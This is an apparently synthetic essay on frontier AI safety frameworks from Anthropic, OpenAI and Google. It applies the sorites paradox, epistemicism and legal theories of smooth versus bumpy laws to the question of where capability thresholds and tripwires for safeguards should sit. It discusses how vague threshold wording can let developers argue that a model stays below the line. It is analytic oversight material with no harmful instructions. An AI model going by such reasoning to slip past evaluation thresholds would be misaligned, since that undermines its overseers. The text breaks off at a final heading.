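# Vague capability thresholds in AI safety: what the sorites paradox and fuzzy epistemicism imply for where tripwires should sit

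## Capability thresholds and the sorites paradox

AI developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether their most advanced models can do, or help people do, things that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a country's computer systems. Developers also publish policies, usually called safety frameworks, that link the results to actions. Each framework centres on capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them.

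Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published a framework after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Lawmakers have begun to rely on these documents. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although what legally counts as a violation remains unclear. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework.

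The thresholds in these frameworks contain vague terms, such as "significant help". A term is vague if it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the relevant facts. "Tall" and "bald" are vague in the same way. Vague terms give rise to the sorites paradox, an ancient Greek puzzle that seems to rule out any dividing line between the tall and the not tall. If its reasoning works for "tall", it should also work for "dangerous", and developers who set a threshold are trying to draw a line between the dangerous and the not dangerous.

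### From a threat to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its capability thresholds on specific threats involving biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, one threat is that a person with only a basic technical background uses a model to produce a known type of weapon. A model reaches the High threshold if it can give such a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. A higher threshold, Critical, covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that could carry out the whole production process without a human.

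OpenAI's evaluations cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release. The company tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with its best supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. For each automated test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a level of performance that suggests the model may have reached the capability. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials or expert attempts to draw out dangerous answers, can then check the finding.

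An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for more research. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on safeguards. A model with High biological capability needs protection against misuse before the public can use it, and stronger security against theft. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

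This process has a capability threshold, which is stated in words, and an indicative threshold, which is a test result. A tripwire is a measured test result that requires a specified action, and developers usually set it below the corresponding capability threshold. OpenAI's indicative thresholds are close to tripwires, but reaching one leads to a judgement by the committee instead of a specified action, and the committee also weighs other evidence, such as how sound the tests were.

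Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar pair of thresholds. Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels and places an "alert threshold" below each one, drawing on test results and expert opinion. The alert threshold is meant to flag that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses it, Google analyses how close the model is to the level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of stronger safeguards, but if Google finds that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead.

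Anthropic has moved further from fixed tests. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy defined capability levels with required safeguards for each, and the company committed to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. In the current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. With fewer fixed numbers, more depends on how people interpret the wording.

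### The wording of current thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 8 July 2026. Google published version 3.1 of its own in April 2026, and *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reported in late September that this was still the newest edition. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and may change, because *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework. The table lists thresholds from all three texts, with the vague words in each.

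| Developer | Ability | Vague words |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | "significantly help" |
| Anthropic | Acting on its own, and covertly, in high-stakes settings | "moderate capacity" |
| OpenAI | Helping novices to make known biological or chemical threats | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| OpenAI | Automating cyberattacks from start to finish | "reasonably hardened targets" |
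| Google | Helping actors with low to medium resources to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | "severe scale" |
| Google | Speeding up AI development | "substantially accelerating" |

For weapons, whether a model crosses the threshold depends on the word "significantly" at Anthropic, "meaningful" at OpenAI and "severe" at Google. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It gives no such figure for how much help counts as meaningful, and Anthropic gives none for how much counts as significant. Google's latest version adds a lower tier of "tracked" levels, for harm that is "significant but not severe". This allows a milder response to a milder risk, but it also requires someone to distinguish significant harm from severe harm.

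Some thresholds contain numbers, but a number makes only one term precise and leaves the wording around it vague. One of two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate. In the company's example, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a year at double the rate brings a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9). The factor of two is precise, but it must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation, and that condition is vague. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has the same problem. One of its two tests is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up "sustainably for several months", where "sustainably" and "several" are both vague.

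Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. The criteria most relevant to thresholds concern risk tolerance, meaning the greatest risk a company is willing to accept, and every company scored below 25% on them. The thresholds often relied on subjective words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable quantitative or qualitative conditions. This makes it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

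These scores need careful interpretation because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low marks may be natural in a young field. They also assessed documents rather than conduct, and Anthropic and Google have both revised their documents since. But the wording in the table suggests that the complaint about subjective language still applies in 2026.

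### Vagueness and three things that resemble it

A complaint that a threshold is "unclear" can refer to at least four different problems, and only one of them is vagueness.

Suppose a very large trial shows that a model raises the share of novices who complete a key laboratory task from 10% to 14% (these figures are invented), and everybody accepts the result. Reviewers could still disagree about whether this is significant help, because the word "significantly" in Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" is vague. Testing another thousand novices would not settle the disagreement, because the reviewers already agree about what the model does.

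A word is ambiguous when it has two or more separate meanings. Anthropic's term "AI Safety Level", or ASL, used to refer both to a class of models and to a set of safeguards, so "ASL-3" could mean a dangerous model or the protection around it. In October 2024 Anthropic removed the ambiguity by keeping only the second meaning. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it is not clear whether OpenAI's biological threshold requires a model to enable 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. OpenAI could choose between these readings by writing "a few novices" or "nearly all novices", but both phrases are vague, and only a stated percentage would avoid that.

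A developer can be uncertain whether a model meets a threshold because the facts are missing, even if the threshold's wording is clear enough. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its Astra model. After running more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Further evidence resolved the company's doubt, as one would expect if the doubt concerned the model rather than the meaning of the threshold. Such doubts are common with frontier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, the independent evaluator METR thought it only "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold.

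The remaining problem is dependence on context. Someone who is tall for a child may be short for a basketball player, and whether a model provides "uplift", meaning added help to an attacker, also depends on the comparison. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. OpenAI measures it against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as the baseline for its novel weapons threshold. A model might add a great deal to what people could do in 2021 but very little to what a rival's product already offers them. Naming the baseline solves this problem, and all three companies have done so for at least some of their thresholds. But "meaningful" uplift remains vague, because there are borderline cases on any baseline.

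A real evaluation can involve all four problems at once. Reviewers can isolate the vagueness by imagining that they know everything about the model and agree on the sense of each word and on the baseline. Any remaining disagreement about the threshold is due to vagueness. Epistemicist philosophers hold that vagueness is itself a form of ignorance, because every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. Even on their view, the ignorance is about the word, so more testing of the model would not reduce it.

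### The sorites paradox on a test scale

The sorites paradox takes its name from *soros*, the Greek for "heap". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC, usually gets credit for the first version. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, then two do not, and if two do not, then three do not. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap.

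The argument needs a sorites series, which is a row of cases that runs from a clear non-instance of a word to a clear instance, or the reverse, with each case barely different from the next. The cases must also lie along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, such as the number of grains for "heap". The encyclopedia's examples are heaps, hair and colours. Applying the argument to AI models extends these examples and requires a scale on which to order the models.

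Imagine, then, a test that gives every model a score from 0 to 100. Assume that it measures exactly the ability that matters and makes no errors, so that uncertainty plays no part. A model that scores 40 or less is clearly not dangerous, and a model that scores 80 or more clearly is. In between, danger rises evenly by degrees:

degree of danger = (score − 40) / 40

A score of 60 gives a degree of 0.5, and each extra point adds 0.025. Philosophers disagree about whether a word like "dangerous" applies by degrees. The paradox depends only on the clear cases at the two ends and the small steps between them, not on the formula.

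Now take 41 versions of a model. The weakest scores 40, the next 41, and so on up to 80. The step-by-step form of the paradox, which logicians call the conditional sorites, goes as follows:

- The version that scores 40 is not dangerous.
- If the version that scores 40 is not dangerous, then the version that scores 41 is not dangerous.
- If the version that scores 41 is not dangerous, then the version that scores 42 is not dangerous.
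- And so on, up to: if the version that scores 79 is not dangerous, then the version that scores 80 is not dangerous.
- Therefore, the version that scores 80 is not dangerous.

The argument has one starting premise and 40 conditional ones. Its only rule of logic is *modus ponens*, which leads from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B", and it applies this rule 40 times. The starting premise is true by the set-up of the scale. The conditionals rest on a principle called tolerance, which says that a very small difference cannot change whether a vague word applies. One point on the scale might be a single extra test question, and it is hard to believe that one question separates a safe model from a dangerous one. Yet the conclusion is false, since a model that scores 80 is clearly dangerous. Replacing the 40 conditionals with one general premise ("for every score from 40 to 79, if a version with that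 score is not dangerous, then neither is the next one up") gives the same result by mathematical induction.

An obvious reply is to reject one of the conditionals, but this puts a sharp boundary between two nearly identical models. In standard logic, for example, "if the version at 59 is not dangerous, then the version at 60 is not dangerous" is false only if the version at 59 is not dangerous and the version at 60 is.

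The line-drawing form starts from this point:

- The version that scores 40 is not dangerous.
- Not every version in the series is free of danger, because the version that scores 80 is dangerous.
- Therefore, somewhere in the series there is a version that is not dangerous right next to a version, one point higher, that is.

If some of the versions are dangerous, one of them must have the lowest score. That version cannot be the one at 40, so there is a version one point below the lowest-scoring dangerous one, and it is not dangerous. The argument does not assume tolerance, and its conclusion contradicts tolerance. The boundary could lie in any of 40 places, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one of them. Google's framework defines a Critical Capability Level as the "minimal set of capabilities" with which a model could lead to severe harm. On the example scale, that minimum would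 be the lowest-scoring dangerous version. The line-drawing argument seems to prove that this version exists, but nobody can identify it.

The step-by-step argument also works in the other direction. The version that scores 80 is dangerous. One point cannot make the difference, so the version at 79 is dangerous too, and so is the version at 78. After 40 steps, it follows that the version at 40 is dangerous, which is also false. The downward argument needs no new assumptions about the steps, because "if 79 is not dangerous, then 80 is not dangerous" is equivalent in standard logic to "if 80 is dangerous, then 79 is dangerous", and the same holds for the other 39 conditionals.

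In policy arguments, the sorites paradox favours neither caution nor speed, because its reasoning can run in either direction. A developer might say that each new model is only a little more capable than the last harmless one, until it has released, without safeguards, a model that scores 80. A critic can start from the top of the scale and use the same conditionals to demand the strictest safeguards for a model that scores 40.

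The encyclopedia also describes an informal version, the "forced march", in which a person judges the cases one by one. A safety reviewer would start at a score of 40 with "not dangerous", then judge 41, 42 and so on. If the verdict never changes, the reviewer ends up clearing the version at 80. If it changes at 57, the reviewer has to explain how 56 is different, and can only say that the score is one point lower. Companies do not release models in steps this small. A company whose models score 45, 62 and 78 never has to compare two nearly identical versions, and may not notice the problem. But it faces the problem when it writes its policy in advance and has to choose the score at which safeguards begin.

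### Does a line need a natural place?

Most theorists of vagueness believe that the paradox's argument contains a mistake, but they disagree about where it is. Whether "dangerous" has a sharp boundary depends on the answer. In practice, a developer must decide what to do with a model at 59 and a model at 60.

Suppose a company's policy requires strong safeguards for any model that scores 60 or higher. A critic could object that this line is unjustified, because a policy should treat two models differently only if there is a relevant difference between them, and the one point between 59 and 60 cannot make the difference between a dangerous model and a safe one. The same objection would work against a line at 45 or 75, so it is an objection to having any line. A company that wants to release the model at 60 could raise it, and so could a campaigner who wants safeguards on the model at 59.

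The objection would fail if capability had a natural line, such as a score at which models could complete an attack that models scoring one point lower could not. Some real capabilities may have such a line, though this is an empirical question. The example scale leaves out such jumps because the problem is harder when danger grows smoothly.

In that case, the objection depends mainly on the claim that a policy may treat two models differently only if there is a relevant difference between them. That claim is about what a company may do, while the sorites paradox is about where the word "dangerous" begins to apply. Someone could therefore accept that no single point turns a safe model into a dangerous one and still think that safeguards should begin at 60. Whether that position is reasonable depends on whether a chosen line can be justified when there is no natural one.

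## The case against a sharp cut-off: treat danger as a matter of degree

The best argument against a sharp cut-off is that too much changes at a single score. A critic can make this argument while accepting that a company has to start acting at some score, and without claiming that one point cannot make a model dangerous.

Under the earlier policy, safeguards begin at 60. If models below 60 get none, the company leaves the model at 59 unguarded and puts the model at 60 under every protection it has because of a difference of 0.025 in their degree of danger. Yet it treats the models at 41 and 59 alike, although they differ by 0.45, 18 times as much.

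The complaint rests on the principle that differences in treatment should be proportional to differences in what matters. One extra point of capability justifies slightly stronger safeguards, but not a leap from none to all. This argument assumes that danger comes in degrees, as risk and expected harm do, but the critic can make it without believing, as fuzzy epistemicists do, that the sentence "this model is dangerous" can be true to a degree.

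Legal scholars have debated a similar argument, which Segev calls the Continuity Argument in *Continuity in Morality and Law*. Its first premise is that morality is usually continuous, meaning that a gradual change in one morally important factor brings a gradual change in another. Its second is that the law should usually track morality. The conclusion is that the law should often be continuous too. Replacing blame with danger and punishment with safeguards gives a parallel argument for graded safeguards.

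Segev raises doubts about both premises. Many people think there is an important difference between a permissible action and a wrong one, even when the two are almost equally good. On that view, a tiny difference in danger could separate a model that a company may release from one that it may not. But Segev thinks rightness itself comes in degrees, while accepting that this is a minority position. The doubt about the second premise is harder to answer. Whether a rule should track morality closely depends on its practical effects, and Segev thinks the law is as likely to be too continuous as not continuous enough. The same uncertainty applies to safeguards, with which we have much less experience.

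### Smooth and bumpy laws

In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), the law professor Adam Kolber describes laws as smooth or bumpy. A law is smooth when a gradual change in an input, such as how blameworthy an offender is, causes a gradual change in an output, such as the length of the sentence. A dimmer switch works the same way. A law is bumpy when a gradual change in the input sometimes has no effect and sometimes has a dramatic one. An ordinary light switch is bumpy because moving it does nothing until it reaches a critical point, when the light comes fully on.

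In Arkansas, a person who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school may face ten extra years in prison. The extra sentence is the same at 100 feet as at 900 feet, but it disappears at 1,001 feet, where the seller is hardly less to blame. Kolber calls the gap between the sentence a person should get and the nearest one available "rounding error", and in criminal law it can amount to years in prison.

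A smoother version of the law might add ten years for a sale right beside the school and reduce that by one year for every 100 feet of distance (these figures are invented). A seller at 900 feet would then get one extra year, and a seller at 990 feet about five extra weeks. The law would still have a line at 1,000 feet, but crossing it would change the sentence very little. Kolber accepts that the law must draw lines but argues that much less could depend on them.

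Some areas of law have already made this change. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, accident victims who were even slightly at fault could lose all their compensation. Most American states now use some form of comparative negligence, which in its pure form reduces compensation in proportion to the victim's fault. A victim who suffers $100,000 of harm and bears 5% of the blame would receive $95,000 under the pure form and nothing under the old rule.

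### Drawing lines in the dark

A second argument concerns how people choose where to draw a line. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, imagines a hundred women standing in order of height and asks where the tall ones begin. Nobody can answer sensibly without knowing what the line is for, because being tall enough to reach a top shelf is different from being tall enough for professional basketball.

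American jurors often face this problem. A driver who kills a pedestrian through ordinary recklessness may be guilty of manslaughter, but if the recklessness shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life", the crime may be murder. Recklessness increases by degrees between the two, and the phrase gives jurors little help in deciding where murder starts. Courts usually don't tell them what sentence each crime carries. If jurors knew that manslaughter carried up to ten years and murder eleven or more, they could ask whether this driver deserved more than ten.

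OpenAI's safety committee is in a better position when it decides whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help, because the company's framework states which safeguards follow from the High threshold. The committee can therefore ask whether the help is great enough to justify those safeguards. A modest amount might be enough if the threshold only triggered closer monitoring of conversations, but the committee could reasonably ask for much more if it triggered a halt to development.

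Comparisons between companies are harder. Kolber points out that two families may both "ground" their children, one for a day and the other for a month, and the shared word hides the difference that matters. If one AI company responds to a crossed threshold with extra monitoring and another with a ban on release, they have reason to read "significant help" differently. So if one company's model has crossed its threshold and a rival's has not, we may still know little about which model is more dangerous.

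The consequences attached to a word can also change over time. In 1976 the US Supreme Court relied on an old common-law rule that officers need no warrant to arrest someone for a felony. But far fewer crimes used to count as felonies, and even kidnapping did not. A company creates a similar problem if it keeps a threshold's wording but changes the safeguards it triggers, because its earlier decisions about what counts as "significant" are no longer reliable precedents.

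### What a dial for safeguards would need

The simplest smooth policy would make the strength of safeguards equal to the degree of danger. On the example scale, a model would get a quarter of full protection at a score of 50, half at 60 and all of it at 80. A company could tighten some safeguards gradually, for example by reviewing a larger share of conversations or lowering the level of suspicion at which a filter blocks a request. But it either publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, or keeps them private. Kolber finds similar gaps in criminal law, where the step from no nights in prison to one is much greater than the step from 999 to 1,000.

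Smoothness has other drawbacks. Deciding whether someone has crossed a line usually takes less work than determining exactly where they stand. Fixed rules can also give people clearer warning of what will happen to them, and they leave less room for bias. Kolber imagines a law that forbids people to "engage in any criminally culpable act" and punishes them in proportion to their guilt. This law would be very smooth, but nobody could tell in advance what it prohibited, and judges would have far too much discretion.

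A framework that promised only "safeguards in proportion to danger" would have the same defects. The SaferAI review found that outsiders already struggle to predict what AI companies will do. The company would also judge what was proportionate, and it would save money by making a low estimate. A published formula would reduce this problem if the company could measure danger on a single scale.

Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, doubt that such scales usually exist. Giving 60% of the punishment to a case that is 60% of the way to being a crime assumes that people can put the cases in the middle in order. In an example they borrow from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, a thousand people scattered around Hyde Park and six people shouting outside a government building might both be borderline crowds. A seventh person would make the small group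 more of a crowd than it was, but not necessarily more of a crowd than the thousand, because "crowd" depends on both number and density and no formula fixes how much each one counts.

The same could be true of AI models. Suppose one model gives novices clear laboratory instructions, and another helps experts design new organisms. Perhaps neither is more dangerous overall, and a small improvement in one might not make it more dangerous than the other. The example scale avoids this difficulty only on the assumption that a single score captures everything relevant.

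This is a serious objection to a single dial, but it applies equally to a single cut-off, which also needs a scale. Companies can still compare two models when one is at least as capable as the other in every respect. They can also use a separate dial for each threat, as current frameworks do when they set separate thresholds for biology and cyberattacks.

### Warning levels between two biological thresholds

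A company can approximate a continuous scale by adding intermediate steps. One 2026 proposal would add them between Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold, which covers novel ones. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that the model met CB-1 but not CB-2. It introduced protective measures for both risks, so it acted on the novel-weapons risk before the threshold required it to.

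The proposal mainly argues that thresholds like CB-2 bias decisions towards "not crossed", and that this can happen even if everyone acts in good faith. No company can ethically test whether its model could take someone all the way to a working novel weapon, so evaluators have to rely on partial evidence, such as written plans or single laboratory tasks. They need evidence that a model is close to enabling the whole process to conclude that it has crossed CB-2, but they need only find one missing or uncertain step to conclude that it has not.

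Under the proposal, CB-1 and CB-2 would remain as red lines, and each new level between them would concern a bottleneck, a step that currently holds attackers back. The levels might separate gaps in knowledge from difficulties in carrying out the work. The triggers would be results that a company can collect, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help, or how much a human has to correct its work. The company would decide in advance which results require stronger protection, and would have to justify any decision not to act on such a result.

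The proposal leaves the levels to experts and does not set numerical triggers or match a safeguard to each level. In a hypothetical version, a model might reach the first level when novices using it finish a planning task in half the time that novices with only the internet need. The company would then have to monitor more conversations about biology. A model might reach the second level when experts checking its work need to correct fewer than one in ten of its steps, and the company would then have to check the identity of users who want advanced help. Both triggers are measurable, but the experts setting them would still need reasons for choosing "half" and "one in ten".

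### Missing rungs on a ladder to harm

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, uses ladders and gates to explain why bottlenecks matter. A gate is the point at which a particular harm, such as the release of a lethal pathogen, becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is whatever helps the actor reach the gate, including expertise, money, materials and equipment. Every actor starts with some rungs, and AI can supply some of the missing ones by writing code, making plans or working out why an experiment failed.

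The same model can therefore bring a trained expert to the threshold while leaving a novice far below it. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of practical steps. These results are compatible because writing a plan is only one step toward causing harm, so a company should not treat a high score on a planning test as a direct measure of danger.

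CSIS recommends that safeguards protect the specific barrier that AI is weakening. If a model makes it easier to design genetic material, for instance, companies that manufacture DNA could screen their customers and orders more carefully. This is more precise than tightening every safeguard at once, and it does not require one overall measure of danger.

Whether danger rises smoothly depends on who the potential attackers are and what they lack. For a single actor, nine of the ten capabilities needed for an attack may achieve nothing, and the tenth may make the attack possible. Across many actors, danger can still rise gradually. Suppose there are 1,000 potential attackers, of whom 100 lack one capability, another 100 lack two, and so on up to ten. If a model supplies these capabilities one at a time, each enables another 100 people to attack. But if nearly all 1,000 lack the same capability,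 such as practical laboratory skill, a model that supplies it could cause a sudden jump in danger, and that would be a natural place for a sharp line.

### The continuum fallacy

Where danger does rise smoothly, a critic might again object that no company can justify choosing a particular score, because none is special. This is the continuum fallacy, which some logic textbooks call the argument of the beard. In *The Argument of the Beard*, Walton (1996) found no textbook use of that name earlier than Robert Thouless's in 1930. Thouless's version of the sorites adds hairs to a man's chin. There is a difference between a beard and a bare chin, even though it would be easy to mock anyone who saw no beard at 29 hairs and a beard at 30.

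Walton also discusses a student who cannot join a class limited to 60 people. The student complains that one more person would not matter and that the number is arbitrary. Both claims may be true, since a limit of 61 might work equally well, but they do not make the limit unreasonable. The critic of cut-offs must also assume that a rule may use a number only if the number is special in itself. That assumption would also rule out minimum ages for driving and voting, which few people would accept.

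Speed limits are another common example. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a survey of the philosophical literature, explains that a limit of 28 or 32 miles per hour might save as many lives as a limit of 30. The exact choice is somewhat arbitrary, but this does not matter as long as the limit is in the right region.

The critic's best reply is that whoever draws the line must still justify roughly where it sits. A town council could not defend an 80 mph limit outside a school by saying that every limit is arbitrary. Similarly, a company that starts its safeguards at a score of 60 may prefer 60 to 59 or 61 simply because it is a round number, but it has to explain why it did not choose 45 or 75. If it chose 75 because most of its planned products score below that, it could not defend the choice by saying that it had to draw a line somewhere.

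The reply allows well-chosen cut-offs and fits Kolber's view that people should consider the consequences when they draw lines. The complaint about proportion still applies, because it never depended on the continuum fallacy. A company may have good reasons to put its line near 60 but no good reason to start every safeguard there.

### Several lines in place of one

Warning levels replace one large jump in safeguards with several smaller ones. Suppose a company replaces its line at 60 with lines at 45, 55, 65 and 75, and adds a quarter of its full safeguards at each. A model at 54 now gets a quarter of the full safeguards and a model at 55 gets half, although they are almost equally dangerous. The objection to the old line at 60 applies to each of the four new lines.

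Less is at stake in each of them, however. Under the single line, a model at 60 received full protection for a danger of degree 0.5, a mismatch of 0.5. With four lines, the mismatch never exceeds 0.125. But disputes may become more common, because every model between 40 and 80 is now within five points of a line. Which design is better depends on how bad it is to protect a model too little or too much, and on the cost of the extra evaluations.

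A continuous dial would have no jumps, but the company would still have to decide where it starts. Kolber accepts a similar minimum in criminal law, because the state should not punish people for trivial wrongs such as a modest betrayal of a friend. The dial starts at 40 on the example scale, but someone could argue for 45. If it still reached full strength at 80, that change would reduce the protection for a model at 60 from 50% of the full level to 43%. With a single cut-off, moving the line from 60 to 65 would remove all of that model's safeguards.

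## Epistemicism: a sharp line exists but cannot be known

Epistemicists believe that the word "dangerous" already has an exact boundary, which no company chose and nobody can find. On this view, one version on the example scale is the lowest-scoring dangerous model. If that version scores 58, the version that scores 57 is not dangerous, but no amount of testing or argument could establish that the boundary falls there.

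The best-known defender of the view is the philosopher Timothy Williamson. He holds that as grains of sand are removed from a heap, there is one particular grain whose removal means it is no longer a heap, but we can never know which grain.

### One false step in the sorites

Epistemicists accept the line-drawing argument, whose conclusion is that a dangerous version sits right next to one that is not dangerous. They reject the step-by-step argument because exactly one of its 40 conditionals is false. If the boundary is at 58, the false one is "if the version at 57 is not dangerous, then the version at 58 is not dangerous". According to *Epistemicism and the Sorites Paradox* (2019), the step-by-step argument is tempting because we cannot find the boundary and wrongly conclude that there isn't one.

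Epistemicism allows danger to come in degrees, as height does, but holds that the sentence "this model is dangerous" is either true or false, a principle philosophers call bivalence. For an epistemicist, the 0.5 that the scale gives a model at 60 measures how dangerous the model is, not how true the sentence is.

Epistemicism's main attraction is that it keeps standard logic. Jackman (2004), in *Temporal Externalism and Epistemic Theories of Vagueness*, points out that mathematics and science rely on this logic, while rival theories often require unintuitive rules of reasoning. Epistemicists also argue directly against any middle ground between true and false. Suppose that "the model at 60 is dangerous" is neither. The sentence would be true if the model were dangerous, and it is not true, so the model is not dangerous. But the sentence would be false if the model were not dangerous, and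 it is not false, so it is not the case that the model is not dangerous. To avoid this contradiction, a critic has to loosen the connection between a sentence's being true and things being as it describes, or give up part of standard logic.

### Why nobody can find the line

If the boundary exists, epistemicists need to explain why even an expert with all the facts cannot locate it. Williamson's explanation in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri* is based on the idea that knowledge requires safety from error. A spectator might look around a stadium, come to believe that exactly 31,406 people are there, and happen to be right. The spectator would not know this, because they would have believed the same thing if one more person had come.

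The argument about vague words, often called the margin-for-error argument, has a similar structure:

1. A person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it.
2. The boundary of "dangerous" depends on how people use the word.
3. If people had used the word slightly differently, the boundary would have been somewhere else, such as 59 instead of 58.
4. Nobody can detect the effect of such small differences, so a reviewer who believes that the boundary is at 58 would still have believed it.
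5. The belief would then have been false. So even if the reviewer is right about 58, they could easily have been wrong, and they do not know it.

The argument also covers judgements about single models. Suppose small differences in how people use the word "dangerous" could have put the boundary anywhere from 41 to 80. A reviewer who calls the model at 60 dangerous may be right, but doesn't know it, because the same words could easily have been false. A model at 85 is dangerous wherever in that range the boundary falls, so the reviewer can know that it is. The theory therefore explains why we are ignorant about borderline cases while still allowing us to know about clear ones.

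According to Williamson, "Jack is bald" could have had a different truth value if Jack had had a different amount of hair, or if people had used "bald" with a slightly stricter standard. Only the second possibility produces vagueness, so better tests of a model cannot remove the vagueness.

The argument also limits how precisely companies' thresholds can be compared. "Furze" and "gorse" name the same shrub, but people can learn either word without the other, and their uses could easily have drifted apart. Williamson concludes that it is unclear to speakers whether the two words apply to exactly the same plants, even if they do. The same reasoning would apply to "significant" help in Anthropic's framework and "meaningful" help in OpenAI's, so nobody could know that the two words drew the line in exactly the same place, even if they did.

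Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, argue that this account of our ignorance fails even if vague words do have sharp cut-offs. Yli-Vakkuri (2016), in *Epistemicism and modality*, says that epistemicism appears to be the simplest and most conservative theory available, but that critics have found problems that seem serious, and he offers only the start of an answer. This dispute matters less to a company than to philosophers, because nobody on either side claims to know where the boundary is.

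### Gaps and degrees have hidden boundaries too

Calling borderline sentences neither true nor false does not avoid hidden boundaries. Suppose "this version is dangerous" is false up to a score of 52, neither true nor false from 53 to 66, and true from 67. There are now two boundaries, one between 52 and 53 and another between 66 and 67, and nobody knows where either boundary lies. Anyone who rejected epistemicism because they found one unknowable boundary incredible would have to accept two on this view.

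Degrees of truth lead to a similar problem. In *How to Resist Epistemicism*, MacFarlane (2019) imagines all human beings standing in order of height. Even if "tall" applies to people to different degrees, there is still a shortest person who is completely tall, standing next to someone slightly shorter who is not quite completely tall. We have no way to find this pair. The degree reaches 1 at exactly 80 on the example scale only because the scale is invented. Nobody could say at what point "this model significantly helps novices" becomes completely true.

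MacFarlane rejects hidden boundaries altogether because, he argues, speakers cannot coordinate on a line that nobody knows. But he concedes to the epistemicists that if a theory of gaps or degrees still has unknowable boundaries, its supporters must explain why we cannot know them. Once they have an explanation, he thinks, they might as well keep bivalence.

A supporter of degrees of truth could answer that the step from completely true to almost completely true is easier to accept than the step from true to false. This is reasonable, but the smaller step does not make the boundary any easier to find.

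### Watson's defence of tolerance

Many people reject epistemicism because it conflicts with the principle of tolerance. Most epistemicists accept this conflict as a drawback of their view. Watson (2026), in *Vagueness*, argues that they don't have to, because our intuitions never supported the principle that causes the paradox.

His first argument is about how we form these intuitions. When we try to imagine a car going exactly 0.01 miles per hour faster, we can only picture it going a little faster. The sorites paradox depends on a claim about exact units, and we have no direct experience of those. This seems especially true of test scores, since few people can have an intuition about what one extra point on a capability test does.

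Watson's second argument is that the intuition is a generalisation that allows exceptions, like "dogs bark", which is true even though some dogs don't. Likewise, an epistemicist can say that models slightly weaker than a dangerous model are also dangerous. If the boundary is at 58, this holds for every dangerous version in the series except the one at 58. The paradox follows only if the claim holds at every step, so a generalisation with even one exception cannot produce it.

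Critics could reply that the intuition feels stronger than this, because people who say that one hair cannot make a man bald do not seem to mean that it usually can't. Watson's account shows that an epistemicist can accept a weaker form of tolerance, but it is less clear that people believe only the weaker form.

Watson also departs from Williamson by denying that there is a single line. He compares a vague word to a wall that fades from black to white but is printed entirely in tiny black and white dots, with no line dividing the black part from the white part. True and false cases of a vague word mix in the same way throughout the grey zone, because people use the word erratically there.

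On the example scale, this would allow a version at 55 to be dangerous while a version at 60 was not. That is hard to accept if the version at 60 can do everything the other can and more. The idea is more plausible for words that depend on several factors. Baldness, for instance, depends on how the hair is distributed as well as how much there is, so a bald man might have slightly more hair than a man who is not bald. The same could be true of real AI models, whose abilities differ in many ways.

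### A tripwire below the range

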